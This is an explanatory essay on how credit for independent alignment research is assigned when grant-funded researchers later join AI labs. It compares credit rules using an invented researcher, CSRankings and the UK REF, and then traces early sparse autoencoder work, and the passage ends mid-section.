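# Crediting independent alignment research when the researchers later join AI labs

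## Independent alignment research and three questions about its record

Alignment research is the study of how to get AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend, and how to notice when they don't. Some of it is mathematical, such as attempts to define exactly what it means for a system to have a goal. Researchers also run experiments, in which they examine the internals of a trained language model or test how it behaves under pressure. Many alignment researchers work at labs, the companies that train frontier AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Some of them started out alone, on small grants, before any lab hired them.

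An independent researcher does alignment research on a personal grant, a stipend or savings, with no employer directing the work. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, John Wentworth (2021), writing from experience, gives the word "independent" two senses. The narrow sense is self-employment, and the broad sense is having no ready-made agenda, so that the researcher must decide which problems are important as well as how to attack them. A person with a mentor can be independent in the narrow sense but not the broad one. The EA Forum's *Independent research* entry expresses uncertainty about whether collaborative work should count, but treats a bank clerk who studies AI safety in his free time as a clear case. If the test is who directs the work, both count, because two grantees who write a paper together still have no employer directing them, and the bank doesn't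 direct its clerk's research.

The independent model is the practice of funding individuals to do alignment research outside any organisation. When a lab hires a former grantee who has done good work, whether that counts as a success for the model depends on what the model is meant to achieve.

### From a grant to a lab job

Wentworth's start shows how the grant route works. He left a job as a data scientist in late 2018, tried a few things, and got his first grant about a year later. By 2021 he expected to make about $90,000 for the year, and each application took him roughly a day to write. He passes on a rule of thumb from Oliver Habryka, who helped decide on such grants, that successful applicants usually had a proposal that showed a real grasp of the problem, a reference from somebody the grantmakers trusted, or a body of public writing that served the same purpose. Wentworth thought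 newcomers should rely on public writing.

Mentored fellowships are more structured. The best known is MATS, which pairs fellows with established researchers in Berkeley and London. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, 631 people have taken part since late 2021, 75% of alumni now work in the field, and their employers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The same three labs employ some of the mentors for the autumn 2026 cohort, which MATS (2026) advertised as ten weeks with a stipend of $5,000 a month. Labs also run their own fellowships. Anthropic reports more than 200 fellows since early 2025, of whom over 65% have published work from their fellowship, and says that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined the company full-time. The programmes reported these figures themselves, without comparison groups, so the figures show how many fellows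 went on to work in the field or at a lab, but not how many did so because of the fellowship.

Fellows are also hard to classify as independent researchers. They live on a stipend and have no employer, but at Anthropic the mentors pitch project ideas and the fellows choose among them. A count of "independent" successes that includes these fellows partly reflects what lab staff thought was worth doing.

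Researchers often publish between the fellowship and the job. Johannes Treutlein joined MATS in the summer of 2022 under Evan Hubinger, who was then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit. They co-wrote a paper on the risks of predictive models. Treutlein then began a PhD at Berkeley and has worked at Anthropic since 2024.

The routes overlap. According to *A Qualitative Case for LTFF Filling Critical Ecosystem Gaps*, which a grantmaker wrote in late 2024, more than two-thirds of the MATS fellows in a typical cohort apply to his fund. A grant then lets them do useful research and build a record while they look for jobs. When MATS followed up on fellows who had stayed on for an extension in spring 2024, it found that 61% were working full-time on AI safety about five months later and 33% were doing independent research. One person can go through a fellowship, a grant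 and a lab within a couple of years, and all three institutions can then count that person as a success.

### The Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was for years one of the main places where an individual could apply for money to do alignment research. It belonged to EA Funds, a group of charitable funds that grew out of the effective altruism movement. By EA Funds' count, the LTFF made more than 820 grants from 2017 on, totalling just under $35 million, an average of a little over $40,000 each.

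The $35 million covers more than independent alignment research. The fund supported work on the long-term future in general, and its early rounds were mixed, although it focused mostly on AI in later years. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) report lists 27 grants worth $1,650,795, including ones for a pandemic-fighting app, a legal research group, an online economics course and a university lab's computers. On a narrow count that excludes degrees, forecasting and strategy work, and group projects, six of the 27 paid an individual to do technical alignment research. Those six total about $164,000, or a tenth of the money.

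Even those six include people who wanted to stay independent and people for whom independence was a stopgap. Wentworth received $35,000. Alexander Turner received $30,000, his third grant from the fund, for work he had been developing during a PhD. Adam Shimi received $60,000 for a year of research while he looked for a permanent position, which the pandemic had made hard to find. Adam Gleave, the manager who wrote up Shimi's grant, said he set a fairly high bar for long-term independent research because he thought it was hard to be productive in isolation. It helped that Shimi had a PhD and that Hubinger was informally mentoring him for about an hour a week.

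In August 2026 Caleb Parikh, who led the LTFF, announced that it would close. He wrote in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that he and the other managers had other valuable things to do, and that some of the grants they liked best, including grants to individuals, were legally awkward. The fund's successor would not inherit its name, he explained, because the LTFF's track record is "mostly a reflection of particular people's judgement" and a new team ought to earn its own reputation. That successor, the Transformative AI Fund, launched on 11 August, according to EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* (2026) page. It still makes grants to individuals, typically of $10,000 to $150,000 according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page, though its founders stress the need for new organisations.

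At least one outside evaluator has taken the same view of the record. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) declines to carry its assessment of the LTFF over to the successor, since the team is new and the scope has changed. This seems right, but it complicates using the LTFF as evidence for the independent model. If the fund's good grants reflect who chose them, another funder could copy the arrangement exactly and get worse results. If that reasoning holds for grantmakers, it may also hold for grantees, whose good work may reflect who they were rather than the effect of the grant.

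### Authorship, the difference a grant made, and the alternative of a job

People who argue about this record tend to run three questions together.

1. Who produced a given piece of work?
2. What difference did a grant make?
3. Does independent funding do better than employment?

Who had an idea, ran the experiments and paid for the work is a matter of history, but it can still be contentious. Wentworth's 2021 grant was for testing the natural abstraction hypothesis, roughly the idea that a trained model will tend to use the same concepts as people. MATS lists "formalizing natural abstractions" among the research agendas that its fellows have helped develop, and Wentworth was a mentor there in 2022. The two records are consistent, but someone who adds up the successes of the fund behind the grant and of the fellowship may well count this one twice.

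Judging what difference a grant made requires knowing what the person would have done without it, and the historical record doesn't show that. Gleave, one of the LTFF's managers, wrote in the May 2021 report that the fund rarely changed the path of a PhD student's career. He thought that most talented applicants would have found the money elsewhere and that the fund's grants had mostly just got people into a PhD sooner. A commenter on Wentworth's post describes what he did after the fund rejected his application. He had been blogging about alignment in his free time for about a year when he applied, and he kept going alongside a full-time job. A few months later, a different funder who had seen the rejected application offered him a grant.

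Serious people disagree about whether independent funding works better than employment. Wentworth argues for independence on the grounds that the field doesn't yet have the right concepts, so it needs people who aren't committed to an existing organisation's strategy, as employees usually are. *A Qualitative Case* adds that people who hope for a job at a lab may go easy on it, so somebody outside has to be in a position to object. On the other side, Daniel Eth, a guest manager in the 2021 round, listed the risks of working alone for a long time: the research can drift away from what the field needs, there is little feedback, and good results get less attention than they deserve because no organisation circulates them. The disagreement depends partly on whether the next advance needs a new idea or a lot of competent execution, and partly on whether a critic outside the labs is worth having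 even if it means less output.

### One researcher, three possible histories

An invented case shows how the answers to these questions can differ. Ana leaves a software job on a one-year grant and works out a method for detecting when a language model is concealing something. A lab then hires her, and she finishes the method there with two colleagues, who test it on much larger models. The paper comes out under the lab's name. Suppose everyone involved agrees that Ana had the idea and ran the first experiments before she took the job.

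Suppose also, as a large simplification, that useful research comes in units that can be added up, and that Ana produces six in the five years from the start of the grant.

A potential outcome is what a given person would produce under a given arrangement. Ana has three that matter here:

- Y(grant) is her output over the five years if she starts on the grant, including whatever she later does at the lab.
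- Y(lab) is her output over the same five years if a lab hires her at the start.
- Y(neither) is her output if she starts with no grant and no lab job.

Only one of the three values is ever observed. Ana took the grant, so the record includes Y(grant) = 6. The other two are counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened if one thing had been different, so they can't be found in the record. The following three sets of values all fit what can be observed.

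| If Ana is someone who... | Y(grant) | Y(neither) | Y(lab) | Y(grant) − Y(neither) | Y(grant) − Y(lab) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| would have done most of it in her evenings | 6 | 5 | 9 | +1 | −3 |
| needed the grant and works best alone | 6 | 1 | 4 | +5 | +2 |
| needed the grant but works best in a team | 6 | 1 | 9 | +5 | −3 |

In all three rows, Ana had the idea while she was independent. In the top row, that is almost no evidence in favour of the grant, which added one unit. In the bottom row, the grant was well worth making, but she would have produced 50% more if a lab had hired her at the start. Someone who sees only the paper and Ana's CV can't tell which row applies.

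It is easy to forget that Y(neither) need not be zero. In the launch post for the successor fund, EA Funds writes that applicants who can't get money in time may do a PhD or take a secure job instead. Either can leave time for research, as the commenter's evenings did.

"Without the grant" also means different things for different people. No lab had made Ana an offer when she applied, so the natural comparison for her is Y(neither). Shimi was already looking for a job. If the fund had rejected him, he might have found one, and the effect of his grant would then be the difference between his research on the grant and his research in that job.

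Even if we could see Ana's whole row, her case alone wouldn't settle whether independent funding beats employment. That claim is about many people, so testing it means comparing the average of Y(grant) with the average of Y(lab) across the same group. We also have to decide whether to compare output per person or per dollar. *A Qualitative Case* puts the cost of a year of a grantee's time at about $100,000, and a lab that gets more from the same researcher may also spend more on salary and computing.

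Since the missing numbers can't be observed, people estimate them from what they can see, and this can go wrong in several ways. Survivorship bias arises when a reader starts from the people who are still around. *A Qualitative Case* asks readers to think of junior researchers they respect and search for each name together with "LTFF". That search can't find grantees who left the field, though Nuño Sempere's review of past grants did look for them. Selection bias arises because the fund rejected most applicants, so the people it picked might have outdone the rest even without its money. The choice of credit rule, a stated rule for deciding which person or institution a piece of work counts for, can also shift credit for Ana's paper from the fund to the lab, even though nobody did anything differently.

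## How credit moves when a researcher changes employer

Ana began the paper on a grant and published it while working at a lab. Whether it counts as independent research depends on the credit rule, and people seldom state which rule they are using.

### Five rules and one career

Most ways of counting come down to one of five rules.

1. Under the idea rule, a paper counts for whoever was funding the researcher when she had the idea.
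2. Under the work rule, it counts for whoever was funding her while she did the work. If her funding changed halfway through, the two funders split the credit.
3. Under the byline rule, it counts for the institution that appears under her name on the paper.
4. Under the current-employer rule, everything she has ever published counts for whoever employs her today.
5. Under the alumni rule, everything she ever publishes counts for the funder that once gave her a grant.

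Suppose Ana has three papers. She did all of paper A on her grant and published it before she joined the lab, and it has 100 citations. Paper B describes her method for detecting when a model is concealing something. She did half the work on the grant and half at the lab, the lab's name is on the paper, and it has 200 citations. Paper C, a follow-up she thought of and carried out at the lab, has 400 citations. Citations are a crude measure of a paper's usefulness, but anyone can look them up.

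| Credit rule | Paper A | Paper B | Paper C | Independent share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | 100 | 200 | 0 | 300 |
| Work | 100 | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| Byline | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Current employer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alumni | 100 | 200 | 400 | 700 |

Depending on the rule, independent research gets credit for anywhere from none to all of Ana's 700 citations. Under the idea, work, byline and current-employer rules, the lab gets the rest. The alumni rule allows citations to be counted twice. The funder can claim all 700 while the lab claims 600 based on the bylines, so a reader who adds the figures from their two annual reports will get 1,300.

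The idea and work rules come closest to measuring who produced what, but both depend on facts that somebody has to reconstruct. Ideas rarely have a clear date. If a reader thinks paper C was already implicit in Ana's notes from the grant year, the idea rule gives independent research all 700 citations instead of 300. The work rule's result depends on how work is measured. Going by Ana's hours, paper B splits evenly between the grant and the lab, but the lab also paid for two colleagues and for tests on much larger models. If the lab spent nine dollars for every grant dollar, a split by money gives the grant 20 of paper B's citations instead of 100.

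The byline rule avoids this, since anyone can read a title page. Its weakness is that a small change in timing can move a lot of credit. If Ana had put paper B online the week before she started at the lab, the independent share would have been 300, even though the research would have been almost the same.

The current-employer rule can make independent research look worse when a lab hires an independent researcher. Suppose five independent researchers have 20, 40, 60, 80 and 300 citations, an average of 100. If a lab hires the one with 300, the rule credits her papers to the lab. The average among the other four is 50, so independent research looks half as productive as before. If labs tend to hire the researchers with the strongest records, a reader who uses this rule will think less of independent research the more often it leads to a lab job.

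None of the five rules measures what difference the grant made, since they all ignore what Ana would have done without it.

### Professors who move, in CSRankings

Universities also have to decide who gets credit when researchers move, and the people who rank and assess universities use conflicting rules. CSRankings, a website mostly developed and maintained by Emery Berger, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, ranks computer science departments by how much their professors publish at the most selective conferences. According to its *FAQ*, a professor gets 1/N of the credit for a paper with N authors, whoever the other authors are. The database includes only full-time, tenure-track professors who can supervise computer science PhDs on their own, so the shares of company staff and independent researchers are not credited to anyone.

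CSRankings' *Computer Science Rankings* page links to a form for updating a professor's affiliation when she moves. Contributors use the same form to remove her if she leaves for a company, and her entry then goes into an archive. The FAQ has no entry on what happens to papers she wrote before a move, but according to its explanation of shares, a paper can earn a full point if all its authors "end up becoming faculty in the database". This strongly suggests that CSRankings follows the current-employer rule, which credits a department for papers its professors wrote earlier, when they were students or worked elsewhere.

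Ana wrote Paper B with two colleagues, so her share is a third. While she is at the lab, no institution gets credit for that third. If a university then hired her as a professor, and the paper had appeared at a conference that counts, the university's count would go up by a third of a paper, though it had no part in the work. If she later went back to a lab, the university would lose that third.

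This suits the ranking's main audience, prospective graduate students, who want to know who could supervise them now. A professor's old papers are good evidence about that wherever she wrote them. The same approach would be a bad way to decide who deserves credit for paper B.

Credit rules can also change how people behave, which is one reason CSRankings splits each paper among all its authors, not just those in its database. If it counted only authors in the database, a senior professor's share would grow whenever a junior co-author failed to get tenure and left the database. Professors would also have a reason to work with companies instead of other academics, because company researchers would take no share. A professor who wrote a paper with two lab employees would get credit for all of it instead of a third.

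*GOTO Rankings Considered Helpful* (Berger, Blackburn, Brodley et al., 2019) recommends both CSRankings and CSmetrics because they are open about their data and methods. CSmetrics ranks whole institutions, including industrial labs, and ignores authors' job titles. A professor who leaves for a lab drops out of CSRankings, but CSmetrics can include her new employer. The two rankings treat her move differently even though both are transparent, so transparency alone doesn't show which rule is right.

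### The Research Excellence Framework in 2014, 2021 and 2029

In Britain, the rule for crediting research affects how much public research funding a university gets. The Research Excellence Framework (REF) is a periodic exercise in which expert panels grade universities' research, and the results help decide that funding. Each university submits a selection of "outputs", such as papers and books, and the organisers have twice changed the rule for outputs whose authors have moved jobs.

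The UK's 2014 Research Excellence Framework used the current-employer rule. In an article comparing the assessment rounds for the higher-education site Wonkhe, James Coe writes that all the credit for a researcher's output went to the university where they worked on the census date. A university could therefore improve its results by hiring people with good finished papers shortly before that date.

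The economist Nicholas Stern reviewed the exercise in the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Building on success and learning from experience* (2016), and recommended that outputs stop moving with their authors. Coe quotes the review as saying that this should help all universities, including small ones whose strong teams had been potential targets for "poaching". Sweeney, in *Credit for research outputs should go to the originating institution*, adds that Stern was also concerned that the old rules distorted incentives to invest and encouraged rent-seeking, which means competing for a reward without producing anything new. If one university pays Ana for five years and another hires her just before the census, the second is rewarded for work it didn't support, no extra research has been done, and the first has less reason to invest in researchers like her.

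University rankings have run into the same problem. SIRIS Academic's *The affiliation game between Spanish and Saudi Arabian higher education research institutions* describes how the Shanghai ranking uses a list of highly cited researchers, where a single name can lift a university by up to 200 places. The consultancy says Saudi universities had been gaming the list, and since 2015 the ranking has counted only a researcher's primary affiliation.

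When the British funding bodies consulted universities on Stern's proposal, a significant minority supported it, but a majority thought it would stifle mobility. They worried mainly about early-career researchers, for whom a few finished papers might be the best thing they could offer a new employer. The physicist Athene Donald wrote in *Being Stern about Portability* (2016) that she was "rather baffled" by this. But Delgado and Padgett raised the objection again, about the rules for 2029, in *The risk of unrepresentative REF returns hasn't gone away*.

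For REF 2021, the funding bodies compromised and let both universities submit the same output. The new employer could submit anything the researcher had published during the assessment period, while the old employer could submit what she had "demonstrably generated" while she worked there. Bournemouth University's *REF 2021 final decisions published* (2017) explains that this was determined by the date the output first became public. Wonkhe's *Portability within REF remains key to fairness* defends the arrangement, arguing that the old university had supported the research and the new one was investing in the researcher's future work.

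In the 2021 exercise, a university asked whether it could submit work that a member of staff had published "as an independent scholar", a question that bears directly on people like Ana. According to Bournemouth University, the answer was yes, as long as the work met the other conditions. An independent scholar has no previous employer, so only the university that hired her could claim her earlier papers.

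The 2029 rules are stricter about work published before a researcher was hired. Under the REF 2029 (2025) guidance, a university must have a "substantive link" to an output, meaning it employed one of the main contributors for at least a year, at least one day a week, in a job that included research. The contributor must have held that job when the output first became public, or within the two years before, while the research was going on. A job that starts after publication doesn't count. However, a new employer can submit a book or other very long project if it hires the author within five years of publication. One of the organisers' reasons for these rules is that universities should hire people for the work they will do there.

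To compare the three rounds, suppose that a university, rather than a lab, hires Ana. In one version she comes from another university, which paid for everything her grant paid for in the original story. In the other she was working on the grant before the move. Suppose also that all three papers fall within the assessment period, that she spent over a year in each place, and that paper B came out within two years of her move. REF panels don't simply add up citations, but using the same numbers makes the rules easy to compare.

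| REF round | Old university can claim | New university can claim | If she came from a grant, new university can claim | If she came from a grant, counts for nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0 | 700 | 700 | 0 |
| 2021 | 100 | 700 | 700 | 0 |
| 2029 | 300 | 600 | 600 | 100 |

Under successive REF rules, the number of citations a researcher's old university can claim has grown from zero to 300. The combined total for the old and new universities has risen from 700 to 800 to 900, because both could submit paper A in 2021 and both can submit paper B in 2029. The REF's organisers don't seem too concerned about double counting, since they also let several universities submit the same co-authored paper and count it as a whole output for each. A paper by three professors at three universities counts as one paper in total in CSRankings but can count as up to three in the REF.

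No credit goes to the grant in any round, because only universities can submit. Stern's reform protected the place where the research was done only if it was a university. In 2029 the hiring university can't claim paper A either, so a paper that Ana wrote alone on a grant won't count for anyone.

Stern's argument applies only partly to alignment research. Labs don't receive public money for their employees' old papers, so they have little reason to hire Ana for paper A itself, although they may judge from it that she's good. A charitable funder may also be very happy for her to join a lab. But if its donors use the current-employer rule, the funder could still suffer in the way Stern described, because it would lose credit for work it paid for whenever a grantee took a lab job.

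### Whether a well-known employer attracts citations

So far we have assumed that each paper's citation count is the same whoever employs Ana, but the move itself may raise it. In 1968 the sociologist Robert K. Merton described a general pattern in which work by well-known scientists gets more attention than equivalent work by unknown ones. He called it the Matthew effect, after a line in the Gospel of Matthew about more being given to those who already have. Merton was interested in cases where two scientists make the same discovery or write a paper together, and people remember the famous one. If one of Ana's two colleagues on paper B is well known, readers may come to think of the method as his.

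The effect is hard to measure. Famous researchers may get more citations simply because their papers are better, as MIT News' *How the Matthew effect helps some scientific papers gain popularity* points out. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012), in *Matthew*, dealt with this by looking only at papers that already existed when their author's status changed. They studied scientists who had received a prestigious appointment as investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American funder of biomedical research. The appointment couldn't improve articles that were already published. They used a closely matched sample to estimate how many citations those articles would have received without the appointment, and treated the extra citations as the effect of status.

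They found a small, short-lived increase. It was larger where readers had more reason to be unsure about the article's quality, and where the scientist had relatively low status before the appointment. Azoulay told MIT News that recent papers gained much more than older ones, and that papers in new areas of research and in lower-profile journals gained the most.

This description fits Ana quite well. Alignment is a new area, and independent researchers often publish on forums, without journal review. If the result carries over, a lab job would raise citations to her earlier work by more than the average in the study. But the comparison is loose. The biomedical scientists already had academic careers, and their award was a public judgement by experts that they were among the best in their field. A job offer from a lab is less public, and the lab may have made it because of Ana's programming.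 Besides affecting her reputation, the job gives her new colleagues and far more computing power, and she may start to work on something else.

*The Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Across Time and Space* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Sampat, 2011) examines whether scientific knowledge travels with people or is "in the air". It uses a sample of 9,483 elite academic life scientists and tracks citations to articles and patents that predated a scientist's move to a new institution. After a scientist left, researchers at the old location kept citing her earlier articles at almost the same rate, while citations from the new location rose markedly.

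For Ana, this suggests that other independent researchers would keep using paper A and that people at the lab would start using it. The paper was already public, so the new citations from the lab come partly from her presence there to explain it. Someone who credits all of paper A's citations to the grant is therefore including some that are partly due to the hire. The economists also concluded that knowledge may need more face-to-face contact to reach industry than to reach academics. If that holds for AI, hiring the author could be one of the main ways that labs come to use independent work.

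There are reasons for caution here too. A lab that is becoming interested in detecting concealment might both hire Ana and cite her more, even if hiring her had no effect on citations. The scientists in the study were leading figures in an established field, while Ana has one year of research behind her. As an independent researcher, she also has no old location in the sense that they did. She may have shared an office in Berkeley with people who now work at the lab, in which case they had read paper A before she arrived. If the lab uses her method in an internal system without publishing anything, citations won't reflect that use.

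Suppose that 60 of paper A's 100 citations arrived after the lab hired Ana. The hire would account for about five of those 60 if it raised the citation rate by a tenth, and 30 if it doubled the rate. Even 30 is small compared with the range from 0 to 700 that comes from the choice of credit rule.

Paper B could matter more because it carried the lab's name from the start. Neither study covers this case, since both include only work published before the change of employer. If the lab's name doubled the attention paper B got from readers, then 100 of its 200 citations are due to the lab's reputation. The idea rule would still credit all 200 to the grant.

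### Credit that flows back to the funder

When a lab hires a grantee, credit can also move back to a funder or training programme that counts the person's later work as its own success. MATS's figure for alumni who now work in the field is one example, and the search for respected names that *A Qualitative Case* recommends is another.

There is a decent argument for counting this way. A grant to a beginner pays partly for training, and if the training works, most of the benefit comes in the job it leads to. A funder that wanted to get Ana into a lab can reasonably regard paper C as part of what it paid for. The current-employer rule would give that funder no credit for the paper, even though the grant achieved its purpose.

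The alumni rule doesn't limit how much credit a funder can claim. The funder gets all of Ana's 700 citations whether it paid for a month of her time or three years, and the total grows for as long as she keeps publishing. REF 2029 treats former employers more strictly. If we treat Ana's one-year grant as a job, the funder can claim 300 citations from paper A, which came out during the grant, and paper B, which she partly researched on the grant and published soon afterwards. It can't claim paper C, because she did none of that research on the grant. A ten-week fellowship would fall short of the one-year minimum, so its funder would get no credit, which seems too harsh if the fellowship is where she learned to do research.

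In 2021, according to Times Higher Education, the REF's funding bodies decided to let universities submit work by academics they had made redundant. For the 2029 REF, a university can't claim a paper published after the author left through compulsory redundancy. A funder that refused to renew Ana's grant and then listed her lab papers among its achievements would be doing something similar to what the new rule forbids.

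An alumni count is also informative only if it covers everyone the funder paid. Suppose Ana's funder supported ten people, and the other nine all stayed independent and have 20 citations each. The average per grantee is then 88 citations under the alumni rule and 28 under the byline rule. Both are far below the 700 a donor would see if the funder mentioned only Ana.

Paper A can gain credit from the lab's work without anybody claiming it. The lab's paper, paper C, cites paper A, and readers follow the reference. Suppose 40 of paper A's 100 citations come from researchers who found it this way. Under the byline rule, all 100 count as independent, even though 40 depended on work the lab paid for. To separate them, somebody would have to check the citing papers one by one. That is feasible for a single line of research, such as sparse autoencoders or activation steering (two techniques for working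 with a model's internals), but hardly for a whole field.

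## Two research lines that crossed into labs: sparse autoencoders and activation steering

People living on small grants did important early work on sparse autoencoders and activation steering, and Anthropic later published on both. Public records show when most of the steps happened and who paid for many of them, but they are less complete after people change jobs.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

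As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. Most of these numbers don't stand for one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One possible cause is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. This works as long as only a few concepts are active at a time.

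A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to undo this. It takes a list of activations x and rewrites it as a sum of "features":

x ≈ c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + cₙfₙ

Each f is a fixed direction that the autoencoder learns, and each c is a number, zero or above, for how active that feature is on the current piece of text. Training makes the following total as small as possible:

(squared error of the reconstruction) + α × (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

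The first term rewards an accurate copy of x, the second rewards using few features, and the researcher sets the balance between them by choosing α. There are usually more features than numbers in x, so without the second term, infinitely many combinations of features could give the same sum.

If the method works, a person can say what each feature stands for. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues found a feature that was active only on apostrophes. When they removed it from the model's activity, the model became less likely to predict the "s" that follows in words like "let's".

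### From academic dictionary learning to two papers in autumn 2023

The mathematics of sparse coding, or dictionary learning, is much older than today's language models. Bruno Olshausen and David Field wrote about it in the 1990s in their work on vision. Other researchers later applied it to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in earlier language software, and at least one group did so with a sparse autoencoder. In 2021 Olshausen, Zeyu Yun, Yubei Chen and Yann LeCun applied dictionary learning to a transformer, the type of network behind current language models.

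In 2022 Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* showed that superposition can arise naturally in training, and listed dictionary learning as one of three possible ways to deal with it. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tried this approach in December 2022 in Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They made artificial data from features they had chosen, then checked whether a sparse autoencoder could recover those features. To their slight surprise, a very simple one could. Their results on a small real language model were inconclusive, and they published early so that others could work on the problem in parallel.

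The interim report wasn't independent research, because the three researchers did the work at Conjecture, an AI safety company. But Conjecture wasn't a frontier lab, so the report fits neither category in a simple count of "independent" and "lab" work.

Independent researchers took up the work next. According to Bricken and colleagues, Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Smith partially replicated the interim report, as did Robert Huben. One replication post, *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, included new public code because the original was proprietary. By then Sharkey, Braun and Millidge had left Conjecture, and they wrote in *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report* that they'd had little time for the project since the first post. Smith then trained an autoencoder on a six-layer language model and found interpretable features, such as one for dollar signs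 in mathematical typesetting. Cunningham tested the features with an automated scoring method that OpenAI staff had developed.

These posts led to the September 2023 paper. For each feature, the team gave GPT-4 some passages where the feature was active and asked it to describe the feature. A second model used the description to predict how active the feature would be on other passages, and the feature's score was the correlation between its predicted and actual activity. In the model's early layers, the autoencoder's features scored far better than single neurons and several standard alternatives, but the advantage shrank in later layers and nearly disappeared in the last one. The autoencoder also lost information. When the team replaced one layer's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40.

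Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* a few weeks later, on 4 October 2023. Anthropic's researchers studied a simpler model, with one layer and 512 neurons, in much more detail. They learned sets of up to 131,072 features, put all the features from 90 training runs online, and invited outside researchers to comment. One of them, Neel Nanda, trained his own autoencoder on a different model and reported that the core results seemed to replicate.

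### What the lab's resources added

Cunningham and colleagues trained each autoencoder in under an hour on a single graphics processor, using 5 to 50 million lists of activations. Anthropic used 8 billion, at least 160 times as many. Its researchers said that more data made the features look sharper and easier to interpret.

The two teams also differed in how well they handled "dead" features, which never became active on any text. Cunningham and colleagues got mixed results in the MLP layers, the part of the network that Anthropic studied, because many of the features they learned there were dead. In a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to score. Anthropic's team periodically paused training and reset dead features to match inputs that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. Trenton Bricken and Adly Templeton developed this procedure,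 and their co-authors said it was hard to communicate how much work the two had put into adjusting the training.

Some of that was persistence, which a good independent researcher could also supply. But work on larger models also takes money and engineers. Bricken and colleagues estimated that an autoencoder for one layer of a much bigger model could have 20 billion parameters, and that training it might cost more than training the model itself. Anthropic later described engineering as one of the major bottlenecks in interpretability. The post was meant to recruit engineers, so Anthropic had a reason to stress the point, but the 20-billion-parameter estimate supports it.

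### Who paid for the September paper

Five people wrote the paper, and each was in a different position. Cunningham listed two affiliations, MATS and EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group. Aidan Ewart listed EleutherAI and the Bristol AI Safety Centre. Smith, who signed the paper as Logan Riggs, listed only EleutherAI. Sharkey had moved to Apollo Research, another AI safety organisation, and Huben listed no affiliation.

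The funding is easier to interpret. In their acknowledgements, the team named the LTFF as Smith's funder and Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, as Huben's, and said that MATS had greatly helped Cunningham. In the LTFF's report on its grants from May 2023 to March 2024, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues write that the fund had been giving Smith $40,000 every six months for two years, and they list grants of $35,923 for Cunningham and $7,929 for Ewart's part-time research. So everyone on the team except Sharkey had a grant around the time of the paper, and nothing in the paper or the grant report suggests that an employer was directing the work of those four.

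The fund's table lists October 2023 as the award date for both Cunningham's and Ewart's grants. Cunningham's grant was for drafting a paper that had already come out in September, so either the fund had promised the money earlier or the description was out of date. Someone who matched grants to papers by date alone would conclude that neither grant could have paid for the paper, but Zhang writes that the fund supported Cunningham for this work.

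Companies also helped the independent researchers. OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the scoring, and CoreWeave, a computing company, provided EleutherAI with the machines. Members of the OpenAI team that developed the scoring method discussed the experiments with the researchers.

At least one of the five later worked with a lab's researchers. *Dictionary Learning Optimization Techniques*, a January 2025 post from Anthropic's interpretability team, lists Cunningham as an author alongside Conerly and others. It describes how the team trains its autoencoders, which they hope will be a useful starting point for outside groups. Zhang says he believes Anthropic hired "some of the independent researchers" the fund had paid to work on sparse autoencoders, but he doesn't name them. The grant reports and author lists don't show whether Smith, Ewart or Huben took lab jobs, or when Cunningham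 started.

### How each team credited the other

Bricken's team was generous to the outside researchers. They call the September paper a "parallel investigation" by colleagues and write that Sharkey and his co-authors "deserve credit" for concentrating on sparse autoencoders when Anthropic was exploring them as one of several approaches. They also cite the paper as evidence that the method can work on models somewhat larger than their own.

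Cunningham and colleagues say that Sharkey's report motivated their work, and they cite several earlier Anthropic papers, including *Toy Models of Superposition*. They revised their paper on the day *Towards Monosemanticity* came out, so it's unsurprising that the revision doesn't cite it. But anyone who reads only the reference lists will see that the lab credited the independent researchers and got no credit in return for its October paper.

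The acknowledgements show closer contact than the references do. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge thanked Bricken for comments on the interim report. Cunningham and colleagues thanked Adam Jermyn, a main contributor to Anthropic's paper, for feedback on their own. Anthropic's team thanked all four grantees for detailed comments.

People in the field have disagreed about how to divide the credit. Zhang, who says he isn't an expert, described the work on sparse autoencoders by independent researchers and Anthropic as some of the most meaningful progress in AI safety in 2023. When he circulated a draft, a senior figure in technical AI safety objected strongly. This person thought Anthropic's work was much more valuable because it gave other researchers enough evidence to justify building on it, while the independent work did not. Zhang found the argument plausible but not overwhelmingly convincing.

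Problems with dead features and the information lost in reconstruction give the objection some support. But the independent team had tested real language models with several layers, which Anthropic hadn't yet reported doing. Other researchers often cite the two papers together. In a later update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes, one contributor lists both among the papers responsible for "very significant progress" on superposition. The two papers might still differ greatly in value, but none of the five credit rules would reflect this, because they only determine whom a paper counts for.

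Opinion on sparse autoencoders was divided in 2025 and 2026. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports that standard quality measures give similar results on untrained and trained models, while contributors to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) call sparse autoencoders "a valuable tool".

### Whether Anthropic would have got there anyway

Two teams published similar results within weeks of each other. This makes it reasonable to conclude that some of the outside work was not needed, but the conclusion does not extend to all of it.

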